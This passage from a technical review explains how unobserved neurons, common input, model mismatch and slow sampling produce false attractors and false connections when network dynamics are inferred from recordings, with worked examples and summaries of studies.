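where L₂ is the teacher's second-largest eigenvalue. The student's second-largest eigenvalue cannot exceed L₂. With the eigenvalues of the first experiment, 0.999 and 0.2, and 5 percent of the units recorded, the student's largest eigenvalue is at least 0.969. Its time constant could then be as short as 32τ instead of 1,000τ, but the student would still have exactly one slow pattern and a score of at least 4.7.

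For other normal networks the guarantee is weaker, because it limits the range of the student's eigenvalues but not the gaps between them. Qian and colleagues do not rule out that a normal network with many different time constants could produce a student with a single isolated slow one. Neuroscientists usually ask whether a circuit has a line attractor. A student like this will usually have one if the circuit does, but it can also have one when the circuit has none, so a line attractor in the student is weak evidence of one in the circuit.

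### Long chains

Non-normal networks are harder to analyse in general, so Qian and colleagues worked out two families in detail. The first is a chain of n units in which each unit drives the next with strength 1, and the experimenter records the last m. Noise enters at every unit and accumulates along the chain, so near the end of a long chain the fluctuations are large and neighbouring units fluctuate almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.96 in a chain of 500.

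The first recorded unit is driven by an unobserved neighbour. The unit's activity predicts the neighbour's very well, so the fit replaces the neighbour with a self-connection. As n grows with m fixed, the student approaches a chain of m units whose first unit excites itself with strength 1. The student's largest eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0, which is the signature of a line attractor. In calculations for chains of 100 to 1,000 units with 25 recorded, the gap between the two longest time constants widened rapidly once the chain passed a certain length.

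Longer lags help less here than in the two-unit example. If the experimenter records only the last unit of a 500-unit chain, the student's fitted time constant is about 25τ. The unit's activity does last roughly that long, but the student reproduces this persistence by the wrong mechanism. At a lag of 25τ, the unit's autocovariance is about 31 percent of its variance, compared with 37 percent in the student. At 50τ, the values are about 6 and 14 percent, a difference that would be hard to measure in the 300τ of activity to which Qian and colleagues fitted their noise-driven students.

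Eigenvalues are also an unreliable summary of a chain, because small changes in the weights can move them a lot. Changing the weights by an amount δ can move the eigenvalues of an m-unit chain from zero to about δ^(1/m). For 25 units, an error of one part in a million can produce eigenvalues of around 0.6. Qian and colleagues therefore expect several of a student's eigenvalues to be well above zero in practice, in addition to the one that partial recording pushes toward 1.

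### Low-rank networks

The second family consists of low-rank networks, which are popular models of the cortex because their activity stays close to a few dimensions. In a network of rank r, units interact only through r pairs of patterns. In the teachers that Qian and colleagues analysed, the first pattern in each pair drives the second, and the second drives nothing, so every eigenvalue is again zero. Each pair works like the two-unit example, but with patterns spread over the whole network instead of single units.

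In that example, b²/(2 + b²) approaches 1 as the connection gets stronger. The same happens here once for each pair, so a student of a strongly connected rank-r network develops r eigenvalues close to 1. Individual connections need not be unusually strong, because many small contributions add up in a large network.

When recordings were limited in length and noise was weak, only r − 1 of the eigenvalues came close to 1. Students that observed 5 percent of a rank-2 teacher's units therefore had a false line attractor, and students of a rank-3 teacher had a false plane of slow states. Both sets of students matched the recorded activity almost perfectly. Latent variable models fitted to the same teachers also had a few greatly exaggerated time constants, so the problem is not limited to the simple regression.

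### Nonlinear networks and other fitting methods

In a linear student, an eigenvalue above 1 would make the activity grow without limit, so no sensible fit produces one. Real neurons saturate, and when Qian and colleagues gave the teacher and student a saturating response, this constraint no longer applied. If an eigenvalue has a real part above 1, the resting state is unstable and the activity must move elsewhere, such as to a new fixed point or a limit cycle (a closed loop of states that the activity repeats indefinitely).

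Their main nonlinear teacher had 500 units and a stable resting state, to which its activity returned in decaying oscillations. The largest real part among its eigenvalues was 0.5. They fitted students by four methods:

- **MAP** (maximum a posteriori estimation) is the regression described above, adapted to the nonlinear response.
- **CORNN** rewrites the fitting problem so that it has no misleading local solutions. It requires a slightly different rate equation, and Qian and colleagues changed the teacher to match.
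- **BPTT**, or backpropagation through time, runs the student, measures its errors and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
- **FORCE** corrects the weights continually while the student runs.

The CORNN student was trained on 5 percent of the units and the other three students on 10 percent. All four methods produced the wrong attractor structure. Several overestimated the eigenvalues and produced a permanent oscillation where the teacher's decayed. In a different test, with rank-3 teachers and 5 percent of the units recorded, MAP students had stable fixed points that the teacher lacked or were missing some that it had.

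Because four such different algorithms agree, a quirk of any one of them is unlikely to be the cause. The nonlinear results are individual examples from teachers chosen to be strongly non-normal, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Qian and colleagues describe their simulations as proofs of concept, not as claims about frequency. The FORCE fit used only the first sixth of the recording, because fits to all of it failed to reproduce the activity at the start.

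### Giving the student more units

Qian and colleagues recorded 10 percent of a non-normal teacher's units and enlarged a BPTT student by 200 units to stand in for the unobserved ones. The student still overestimated the eigenvalues. Extra units allow a student to represent a sequence, but the training doesn't require it to use them that way.

Later work by two of the same researchers suggests why it might not. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks on tasks instead of recordings. In one task, a network had to add up one of two noisy inputs, depending on a cue. All 40 networks they trained, each from different starting weights, solved it with line attractors, one for each cue.

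They then trained more networks with a penalty that increased the better a new network's activity could linearly predict the first network's activity, excluding the part needed for the output. These networks solved the task with oscillating activity instead of storing the total in fixed points. On the three-bit memory task, for which Sussillo and Barak found eight stable fixed points, one alternative network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories, although its output was slightly less clean. On an angle memory task, an alternative network did better than the standard ones when noise and memory demand were both high, but worse when memory demand was low.

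These tasks therefore did not require attractors, but ordinary training produced them every time. If gradient descent is also biased toward attractors when it fits recordings, that would explain why 200 extra units made so little difference. Qian and Pehlevan did not test this, and fitting the activity of many recorded units constrains a network much more than training on a task does.

### Using the past of the recording

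Another remedy, based on Takens's theorem, is to replace the unobserved variables with past values of the recorded ones, a method called delay embedding. Qian and colleagues tried this on recordings from their two integrators, using 5, 10 and 20 delays at three spacings, and plotted the two strongest patterns in the result. The plots did not appear to distinguish the line attractor from the chain.

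This is a weak test of the approach. The longest list covered only about 4τ, a small fraction of the time that either network held its memory. Two dimensions are also very few for displaying a 500-step chain. Both circuits also computed the same running total of the same input, so their strongest patterns should look alike. Qian and colleagues leave a fuller study of delay methods to later work. They also point out that a delay embedding recovers the shape of the dynamics without an equation for how the variables influence one another, so it may be a poor tool for choosing between circuits in any case.

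### The preference for small models

These results are consistent with the theorems. Ho and Kalman's method determines the number of state variables from the data, whereas the students had far fewer than their teachers. Gao and Ganguli's guarantee covers only the shape of the activity, which the students did reproduce.

Experimenters usually choose the smallest latent variable model that explains more than a set share of the variance, although they could choose a larger one. Qian and colleagues argue that this practice necessarily favours attractors. In a non-normal network, a weak pattern can drive a strong one. The weak pattern contributes little variance, so the selection rule discards it, and the model then has to explain the strong pattern's activity without it.

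The two-unit example shows that this can happen even when every unit is observed. Suppose the experimenter records both units, with b = 4. One mixture of the two, mostly unit 1, carries 95 percent of the variance, so a rule that keeps just enough mixtures to reach 90 percent would keep only this one. Fitting the mixture alone gives a self-excitation of 0.89 and a time constant of about 9.5τ, slightly worse than the result of recording only unit 1.

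Qian and colleagues also tested this on the chain from their first experiment, fitting models with two to six latent variables to recordings of all 500 units. They report that the standard rule would select at most two variables, which again produces the false line attractor. Recording more neurons therefore doesn't solve the problem for a latent variable model if the experimenter still summarises them with the same few variables.

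Model selection by variance is a concern because a bad model can still fit well, as these students did. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated datasets for testing such models, likewise warns that close reconstruction of the activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has captured the dynamics.

### Later tests

Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, examined how partial recording affects non-normality itself. Their teachers had 100 units and three slow patterns, with eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In the non-normal versions the patterns also fed one another in sequence. The experimenters could stimulate the recorded units, up to 1,000 times, and fitted a linear student with one unit per recorded unit. They measured non-normality as

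‖JJᵀ − JᵀJ‖ / ‖JJᵀ‖

which is 0 for a normal network and at most √2.

The student underestimated this number when it observed fewer than half of the units, as the work of Qian and colleagues would suggest, and overestimated it when it observed more than half. It got the right value only when it observed nearly all of them. The overall error in the student's connectivity shrank steadily as it observed more units, so recording more units can improve the model overall while making its estimate of this number worse.

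In a second test, Müller and colleagues let the student observe 99 of the 100 dimensions of the activity and varied which one was missing. The student underestimated the network's non-normality when the missing dimension was the middle pattern of the sequence, overestimated it when that pattern was partly observed, and came close to the true value when the pattern was fully observed. Accuracy therefore depends less on how many neurons are recorded than on whether the recording misses an important link in the sequence, which nobody knows beforehand in a real circuit. Like the simplest students above, this one had no variables to stand in for the missing activity, which limits the test. The test also covers only linear networks with three slow patterns.

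The stimulation in these tests reached only the recorded units, and it did not prevent the errors.

*Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) proposes looking for non-normality directly, without first estimating the eigenvalues. It addresses a similar confusion in systems other than neural integrators. When a system's fluctuations become larger and slower, researchers often conclude that it is approaching an instability, for example before an epileptic seizure, but a stable non-normal system can produce the same signs. The method searches a recording for the two-dimensional plane in which inputs have the greatest effect and estimates how close the dynamics in that plane are to amplifying them. It is meant to work even when the data do not determine the full connectivity. It is less clear whether it would work with most units unobserved, because Müller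 and colleagues found non-normality to be very sensitive to a single missing dimension.

Some pairs of circuits may be impossible to tell apart with any method that relies on ordinary recordings. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes two simulated circuits of spiking neurons, one feedforward and one recurrent, each with two brain areas. The researchers optimised both until each neuron had the same average response and the activity on single trials had the same distribution, to make the circuits almost impossible to tell apart even from dense recordings. This case is deliberately hard, but it extends the problem from rate equations to more realistic neurons, and from sparse recordings to dense ones.

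Changing the activity and observing what follows provides evidence that such recordings lack. In simulations with known point and line attractors, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) found that models recovered the latent variables more accurately as the number of interventions increased, especially when the interventions varied in strength and came at irregular times. The accuracy of a model's free-running predictions was a better guide to how well it had recovered the latent variables than the accuracy of its reconstruction of the recorded activity.

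## Simulated and cultured networks: errors in inferred connections

Many researchers fit models to recordings to learn which neuron drives which. The simplest method is the least-squares regression from the previous section. If the network obeys x(t+1) = Wx(t) + noise, its discrete-time form is

Ŵ = S₁S₀⁻¹

where S₀ contains the covariances between units at the same moment, and S₁ contains those between each unit's next activity and every unit's current activity. The inverse of S₀ separates direct influence from mere correlation. For example, if unit 3 drives units 1 and 2, those two fluctuate together, but unit 3 already accounts for this, so the regression finds no connection between them. Statisticians call this explaining away.

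Neurons fire discrete spikes, so neuroscientists often use a generalized linear model instead. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, divide time into bins so short that a neuron rarely fires twice in one. The probability that neuron i fires in a bin is

1/(1 + e^(−U)), with U = bᵢ + Σⱼ WᵢⱼSⱼ

where Sⱼ is 1 if neuron j fired in the previous bin and 0 if it did not, and bᵢ sets neuron i's baseline rate. The fit chooses the weights that make the recorded spikes most probable. Kinetic Ising models, which come from the physics of magnets, are nearly the same but represent a silent neuron by −1 instead of 0.

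### Common input

Explaining away works only if the recording includes the unit responsible for the correlation. Suppose that unit 3 keeps 0.8 of its activity from one step to the next, has a variance of 1, and drives units 1 and 2 with strength 1. Units 1 and 2 also receive independent noise with a variance of 1, and there are no other connections. If the experimenter records only units 1 and 2, the regression estimates a connection of strength 0.27 from each unit to the other and from each to itself. Unit 2 helps to predict unit 1's next step because its activity partly reflects unit 3's activity one step earlier, which is similar to unit 3's current activity. A longer recording makes the estimate of 0.27 more precise but does not move it toward the true value of 0.

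This is the common-input error. *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference* (2015) works through a similar case in an Ising model without time steps. If an unobserved neuron with no bias has a coupling of J to each of two neurons that aren't connected to each other, summing over the unobserved neuron's two states leaves an apparent coupling of ½ ln cosh(2J) between those two neurons. For J = 1, this is 0.66.

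In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, Mehler and Kording (2018) argue that infinitely many causal models with unobserved variables can explain any observed correlation. They also criticize the field's use of words such as "connectivity" and "flow", which suggest a mechanism where there is only a statistical relationship.

### Paths through unobserved neurons

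Unobserved neurons can also relay signals from one recorded neuron to another. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived an approximate formula for the resulting effective coupling, meaning the total response of one recorded neuron to a spike in another. With r for recorded and u for unobserved neurons, as before, it is

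J_eff = Jᵣᵣ + Jᵣᵤ Γ Jᵤᵣ

The matrix Γ describes how the unobserved neurons respond to a small input, including their effects on one another. The second term is a sum over every path that starts and ends at a recorded neuron and passes only through unobserved ones in between. Each path contributes the product of its connection strengths and the gains of the neurons along it, where a neuron's gain is the change in its firing rate per unit of input.

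Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and an unobserved neuron 3, each with strength 0.5, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with strength 0.8. If neuron 3's gain is 1, the effective coupling from neuron 1 to neuron 2 is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The direct signal arrives first, so neuron 2 is briefly excited and then inhibited. Brinkman and colleagues found the same sequence when they simulated such a circuit, and it resembles what experimenters had measured in real tissue. They also built a circuit with two unobserved neurons that produced nearly the same response, so even a perfect measurement of the effective coupling would not reveal the wiring.

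An effective coupling requires a path from sender to receiver, and common input does not provide one. In the theory, common input appears as noise that the recorded neurons share, and a fit that does not model this noise may produce false couplings. The false self-connection of 0.89 in the earlier two-unit example is a similar error, since unit 1's effective self-coupling is zero. Brinkman and colleagues assume an inference procedure free of such errors, so in practice these errors add to the corrections the formula describes.

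The corrections can be large or negligible, depending on the strength of individual connections. Brinkman and colleagues simulated random networks of 1,000 neurons in which each neuron received about 200 inputs. If typical weights are inversely proportional to the number of inputs, the contributions of the unobserved neurons nearly vanish in a large network, even if there are very many of them. If weights are inversely proportional to the square root of that number, each connection is much stronger and the typical correction, relative to a typical true weight, is roughly

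g√(1 − f)

where f is the fraction of neurons recorded and g combines the neurons' gain with the overall strength of the weights. In the strongest networks that remained stable, g was about 0.37. Longer paths add to this estimate, and the correction reached about half the size of a true weight when few neurons were recorded.

Because the formula depends on the fraction of neurons recorded, not their number, recording 1,000 neurons out of a million is no better than recording one neuron out of 1,000. Even with 90 percent recorded, the correction at g = 0.37 would be about 12 percent. Brinkman and colleagues cite experiments on cultured tissue that fit the square-root rule better, which suggests that the larger corrections apply to cortex.

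The corrections also change which neurons appear connected. Only 20 percent of the possible connections existed in these networks, but almost every pair of neurons had some effective coupling, because a large random network nearly always contains a path from one neuron to another.

### Estimating the unobserved neurons

Another approach is to estimate the activity of the unobserved neurons along with the connections. Brinkman and colleagues review two attempts to do this with kinetic Ising models, one by Dunn and Roudi and one by Tyrcha and Hertz. When there were fewer unobserved than recorded neurons, both methods recovered the connections among recorded neurons, and between recorded and unobserved neurons, with reasonably small errors. Connections among the unobserved neurons were much harder to infer, and both methods set them to zero to keep the algorithms stable. Brinkman and colleagues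 conclude from this that the task is nearly impossible in most real experiments, where unobserved neurons vastly outnumber recorded ones.

They suggest that properties of the whole network may be easier to infer than individual connections. For example, *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) infers only the overall strength of recurrence from the statistics of the covariances between neurons. The best fit to the recordings was about 0.82, where 1 is the edge of instability. A model with a strength of 0.1 could match the neurons' variances and average covariance if it received more independent noise, but not the spread of the covariances.

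### Errors with every neuron recorded

Recording every neuron would remove the common-input error but would not guarantee correct connections. Das and Fiete (2020) found that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every neuron inferred connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated (*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*).

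*Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, from Medical Xpress, describes test networks that were rings of neurons. Every neuron had the same pattern of outgoing weights, and a single number scaled all the weights. At low values the network mostly followed its input, like a sensory circuit, but at high values it generated its own patterns of activity, like a memory circuit. These patterns made unconnected neurons fluctuate together, and many different inference methods then produced the same kind of false connection.

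Das and Fiete attribute the error to a mismatch between the fitted model and the true dynamics, which is inevitable with real tissue. A small example shows why a mismatch does more harm when units are strongly correlated. Suppose unit 3 sends unit 1 a drive with a variance of 1. Unit 2 has no connection to unit 1, but its activity equals the same drive plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1. If the model computes the drive correctly, regression gives unit 3 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of 0. Now suppose the model has the time course of the synapse slightly wrong, which adds an error to its version of the drive. We can treat this error as random, also with a variance of 0.1. Unit 2 now tracks the true drive as closely as the model's version of unit 3's signal does, so regression gives each a weight of 0.48. If the noise in unit 2 had a variance of 10, its correlation with unit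 3 would be much weaker, and the weights would be 0.90 for unit 3 and 0.01 for unit 2.

*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (2026) describes a related problem in models that combine coupling between neurons with responses to stimuli and unobserved sources of variability. When several combinations of parameters fit equally well, common fitting procedures systematically shifted the estimates away from the true values. Deciding which parameters to include before estimating their values reduced the error.

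Das and Fiete propose breaking up the correlations with a simple suppressive input that pushes the network far from its usual activity, then using the data recorded shortly afterwards. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) presents this as an alternative to detailed perturbations that control many neurons separately. With enough such data, even simple correlations might give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity, though Das and Fiete say only that the approach might reduce the bias.

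### Fixed and rotating samples

To avoid errors from common input, an experimenter has to record the neurons that supply it, but not necessarily at the same time as all the others. In the three-unit example, one could record units 1 and 2, then units 1 and 3, then units 2 and 3. Together these sessions provide every entry of S₀ and S₁, so the regression correctly finds no connection between units 1 and 2.

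Soudry and colleagues call this a shotgun design, after the method of sequencing DNA from overlapping fragments. They showed that in a large network the likelihood of the spikes can be approximated well using only the neurons' firing rates and covariances like those in S₀ and S₁. Each covariance can be estimated from the periods when both neurons were recorded, without reconstructing the missing spikes.

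Soudry and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a simulated network of 50 neurons. Sixteen of the neurons had no connections to one another but received shared input from the other 34. When the researchers recorded only those 16, the fit produced many false connections among them, even though the recording lasted 500 million time bins. The false connections disappeared when the researchers kept changing which 16 neurons they recorded, while collecting the same total amount of data.

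Their larger test simulated 5.5 hours of recording, or about two million time bins, with 1,000 neurons in the rotating sample and 200 that were never recorded. Detection depended heavily on the share of neurons recorded at once. Among excitatory connections of about median strength, the method found 99.9 percent when all 1,000 neurons were recorded continuously, 34.9 percent when 20 percent were recorded at a time, and 16.1 percent when only 10 percent were. Inhibitory connections were easier to detect because they were stronger, and the method found all of them above a certain strength even when only 10 percent of the neurons were recorded at a time.

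The missed connections are a problem of too little data, which a longer experiment can solve. The required recording time grows roughly as

T ∝ N/p²

where N is the number of neurons and p is the fraction recorded at once. The square appears because both members of a pair must be in the sample together. Going from 20 to 10 percent therefore takes four times as long. With a fixed sample, by contrast, the recording never contains the covariances with the unobserved neurons, and no amount of time removes the error.

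Moving the sample across the network is not enough if some pairs of neurons are never recorded together. For example, a microscope that scans steadily across the tissue never records distant neurons at the same time. Soudry and colleagues propose choosing blocks of neurons at random, or using two scanners that move at different speeds. Neurons that no microscope can reach are never observed. The simulation included 200 such neurons, and they had little effect on the inferred connections, but they made up only a sixth of the network. Stronger common input from unobserved neurons might have to be modeled explicitly.

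Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, applies the same idea to a network of continuously varying units, pooling covariances across sessions and computing S₁S₀⁻¹. For a linear network, two conditions determine W uniquely: every pair must appear together in at least one session, and S₀ must be invertible. If each session includes each neuron at random with probability p, then

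log(N²/δ)/p²

sessions are enough to cover every pair with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 neurons, 10 percent recorded at a time and a 99 percent chance of success, that is about 1,800 sessions, though each can be short.

Simeon's simulations show that covering every pair of units does not guarantee accurate estimates of the connection weights. In networks of 12 units, the typical error per weight was 0.094 when all units were recorded and 0.307 when a third were recorded per session, compared with 0.54 for a chance baseline. The 0.307 figure depends on a correction step that uses known facts about the simulated networks, such as the absence of negative weights. Without that step, the error was 0.592, which is worse than chance.

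The condition on S₀ matters too. With all units recorded but no outside stimulation, the error exceeded 4, because the network's own rhythms left some patterns of activity unexcited. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03. Ulusarslan and colleagues described the same problem of unexcited patterns for single experiments, and rotating the sample does not solve it. Simeon tested no network larger than 30 units and did not compare the method with generalized linear models.

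*Extracting low-dimensional dynamics from multiple large-scale neural population recordings* (Nonnenmacher, Turaga and Macke, 2017) showed that a latent variable model can predict the covariances between neurons that were never recorded together, provided that a few variables drive the whole population. Its simulation divided 1,000 neurons, driven by ten latent variables, between two sessions that shared only 5 percent of the neurons. For pairs never recorded together, the correlation between the predicted and true covariances was 0.99. The method uses the shared neurons to align the two sessions' coordinates, and using several time lags reduces how many it needs, for the same reason that two readings of one unit can reveal another. The method estimates latent variables and covariances, but not the connections between neurons.

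### Graph neural networks

Some of the most accurate recent reconstructions address model mismatch. Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, fitted simulated networks with a model of roughly this form:

dxᵢ/dt = φ(aᵢ, xᵢ) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼψ(xⱼ)

The functions φ and ψ are small neural networks that learn how neurons change on their own and how they affect one another. The two numbers in aᵢ describe the type of neuron i. Training adjusts φ, ψ, aᵢ and W to predict how fast each neuron's activity is changing. The experimenter therefore need not know the neurons' response curves beforehand.

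With 1,000 neurons of four types and 100,000 time points, the learned weights matched the true ones almost perfectly, explaining nearly all of their variation (R² = 1.00). The same was true for the 64 million weights of an 8,000-neuron network with noise. When Allier and colleagues made the model treat all neurons as one type, R² fell to 0.92. This is a small example of the mismatch that Das and Fiete warn about.

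Even the accurate model made poor long-range predictions. When run on its own from a new starting state, it explained 94 percent of the variance in activity after 400 steps but only 36 percent after 800. The students with false attractors, by contrast, reproduced the recorded activity well but with the wrong mechanism.

Allier and colleagues recorded every neuron, so these results do not show that the method works when some neurons are unobserved. In one test they did recover an unknown outside influence that strengthened or weakened the input to half of the neurons, with an R² of 0.99 for both the influence and the weights, but their model already included a term for an influence of this kind that varied over space and time. Thousands of unobserved neurons with separate connections would be much harder to recover. The simulated networks also followed equations of the same general form as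 the model, which real tissue may not.

### A check against cultured neurons

Tests on living neurons are rare because they require an independent measurement of the connections. In *Ensemble learning and ground-truth validation of synaptic connectivity inferred from spike trains*, Donner, Bartram and colleagues (2024) grew rodent cortical neurons on a dense grid of electrodes. They recorded the culture's spikes for about three hours and then measured the currents entering three neurons with a fine glass pipette. By matching these currents to the spikes of other neurons, they identified 26 connections out of 131 possible.

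They compared these with the output of six existing methods that use only spikes, and of a small neural network that combines the six. They had trained this network on simulations alone. Results for four of the seven methods were:

| Method | True connections found, of 26 | False connections |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed cross-correlation | 23 | 30 |
| Transfer entropy | 16 | 22 |
| Generalized linear model of cross-correlations | 14 | 25 |
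| Combined network | 17 | 9 |

The combined network was the most accurate overall, but about a third of the connections it reported were false, and it missed about a third of the real ones. At the same error rates, a larger share of the reported connections would be false in a sparser network, because more pairs would be unconnected. If 5 percent of pairs were connected, as in the simulations Donner and colleagues used for training, about seven in ten reported connections would be false.

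The sample is small, and the reference measurement is itself a statistical inference from currents and spikes. Donner and colleagues note that stimulating individual neurons would give stronger evidence that the connections are real.

In their simulations, synchronized bursts of activity made several methods produce more false connections, as strong correlations did for Das and Fiete. The choice of method also affected conclusions about the whole network. In a separate set of cultures, estimates of how strongly neurons cluster sometimes differed more between methods than between a real network and a randomized one. Donner and colleagues warn that some of the false connections may come from unobserved common input, because the electrodes miss some of the neurons in a culture.

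## Sampling slower than the dynamics

A recording can include every unit and still miss what happens between samples. Functional MRI, which tracks neural activity through blood oxygen, takes a sample every 0.5 to 3 seconds, but a signal typically takes only 10 to 50 milliseconds to get from one neuron to another, as Barnett and Seth note in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016). Slow sampling can make a fast rhythm look slow and an indirect influence look direct. A sensor that responds slowly, by contrast, makes activity look more persistent than it is.

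### Aliasing

A rhythm of 9 cycles per second (9 hertz), sampled 10 times per second, completes nine tenths of a cycle between samples. A rhythm that goes backwards by one tenth of a cycle between samples would produce the same samples, so the activity seems to run in reverse at 1 hertz. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

Aliasing affects the inferred connections as well as the frequency. Suppose unit 1 excites unit 2, unit 2 inhibits unit 1, and their activity circles at 9 hertz. A 1-hertz rhythm in the reverse direction fits the same samples, but its connections are one ninth as strong and have the opposite signs, so unit 1 inhibits unit 2 and unit 2 excites unit 1. Rhythms of 19 hertz in the original direction and of 11 and 21 hertz in the reverse direction fit equally well.

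In general, if a system follows dx/dt = Ax, samples taken a time Δ apart obey

x(t + Δ) = e^(AΔ) x(t)

Recovering A from e^(AΔ) requires a matrix logarithm, which is not unique because adding a multiple of the sampling rate to a pattern's frequency leaves e^(AΔ) unchanged. This aliasing does not affect time constants, because the pattern decays at the same rate in every solution. An artificial network that updates in discrete steps has no activity between steps, so recording every step rules out aliasing.

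Ulusarslan and colleagues proved that sampling preserves the part of a linear system that an experiment can identify, provided that different eigenvalues of A remain different in e^(AΔ). A 5-hertz rhythm sampled at 10 hertz fails this condition. Each sample reverses the sign of the one before, so activity that moves in a circle seems to jump back and forth along a line. In noiseless simulations with sampling steps from 0.05 to 2 time units, the error in the identifiable part stayed near zero. The 9-hertz rhythm also meets the condition, but the data determine only how the system changes from one sample to the next, which is what the regression in these simulations estimates. Several different matrices A can produce the same change.

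### False and missing links

Slow sampling can also mislead when a network updates in discrete steps. Suppose unit 1 drives unit 2 and unit 2 drives unit 3, each with strength 0.5, and every unit keeps half of its own activity. If the experimenter records only every second step, activity has time to travel from unit 1 to unit 3 between samples. The regression then gives a direct connection of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from unit 1 to unit 3, although none exists.

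Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, proved the general rule. If the connectivity matrix is A and the experimenter keeps every k-th step, the standard regression converges to Aᵏ. For the three-unit chain, this gives:

| Steps between samples | Each unit to itself | 1 to 2, and 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
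| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With four steps between samples, the false connection is stronger than the real ones. The time constants are still correct because an eigenvalue of 0.5 per step becomes 0.25 per two steps, which is the same rate of decay.

The skipped steps also create correlations between units at the same moment. Noise that enters unit 1 during a skipped step affects both unit 1 and unit 2 at the next sample. If every unit receives independent noise of equal strength, the regression residuals for units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.18 when every second step is missing. An analyst could mistake this correlation for an instantaneous influence or for common input from an unobserved unit.

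False links can lead to bad decisions about where to intervene. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which an experimenter would conclude that controlling a target variable requires manipulating two others. Manipulating one of them would be enough, because the other affects the target only through it.

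Slow sampling can also hide real connections. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, unit 1's activity is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, unit 2's is multiplied by −0.8, and unit 2 drives unit 1 with strength 0.5. Over two steps, unit 2 can influence unit 1 in two ways. The activity can stay in unit 2 for one step and then cross, which contributes −0.8 × 0.5, or cross first and then stay in unit 1, which contributes 0.5 × 0.8. These contributions cancel, so the regression finds no connection.

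The noise in that example is still correlated, which is some evidence that the units are connected. If the connectivity matrix has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6), this correlation also disappears. With Gaussian noise, a recording of every second step then has the same statistics as one made at the same rate from two unconnected units that each keep about 0.85 of their activity per step.

### What the samples still determine

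No method could distinguish those two networks from every second sample, so recovering connections from slow samples requires an assumption that excludes such cases. Recovering A from Aᵏ means taking a matrix root, and many matrices can have the same k-th power. Aᵏ is also hard to estimate when k is large. For example, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 retains about a thousandth of its strength after ten steps.

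Gong and colleagues found that non-Gaussian noise can resolve the ambiguity. The part of each sample that the previous one cannot predict is

e(t) + A e(t−1) + … + Aᵏ⁻¹ e(t−k+1)

where e is the noise at each step. This is a mixture of independent sources, and A itself is one of the blocks of mixing weights. If the sources are Gaussian, different mixtures can look exactly alike. Otherwise, independent component analysis, a technique for unmixing signals, can determine the weights up to their order and scale. To turn these weights into a unique A, the proof requires a stable system, a known k, noise with a differently shaped distribution at each unit, and no unobserved unit that drives several recorded ones. It also requires either asymmetric noise or positive self-influences, which Gong and colleagues consider usual in neuroscience.

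Danks and Plis (2013), in *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series*, examined what can be recovered without knowing k or making assumptions about the form of the noise or the strengths of the connections. They assume only that influences do not cancel exactly and that the recording includes all common causes. Their results concern groups in which every unit influences every other, directly or through other members. If the lengths of a group's loops have no common factor greater than 1, which a single self-connection guarantees, slow sampling never changes which units belong to the group. If every group meets this condition, slow sampling also never changes which groups are upstream of which.

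Within such a group, however, sufficiently slow sampling makes every unit appear to drive every other unit. In a group of ten units that includes a self-connection, this happens by the time the samples are 18 steps apart, and often sooner. A densely recurrent circuit may be a single group of this kind, in which case such slow sampling reveals only that all its units influence one another.

If the sampling is not that slow, one can search for all the networks that would produce the observed links. Hyttinen and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a network consistent with the observed directed links exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their constraint solver still handled sparse networks of up to 65 units within an hour when given the correct links between units at every second time step, while the previous best method reached 35. The search can return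 a very large set of candidate networks.

*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) offers a stronger guarantee. It proves that one can identify the entire causal structure by using measured stand-ins for the missing values, without assuming a particular form for the influences. The guarantee must still exclude cases where influences cancel exactly, because different structures could then produce the same data. *P-stationary structural equation modeling* (2026) addresses how to identify causal effects when observations are incomplete in time.

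Experiments do not automatically solve the problem either. *Learning Causal Relations from Subsampled Time Series with Two Time-Slices* (2024) describes comparing different interventions as the typical solution. But in the three-unit chain, a pulse to unit 1 would have reached unit 3 by the next sample, so the experimenter would also have to hold unit 2 fixed to learn that the influence passes through it.

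### Granger causality and the sampling interval

Neuroscientists often look for directed influences with Granger causality. A signal y Granger-causes x if the past of y improves the prediction of x beyond what the past of x allows. The usual measure is

F = ln(V₁/V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of the prediction error without y and V₂ is the variance with y. It is zero if y does not help.

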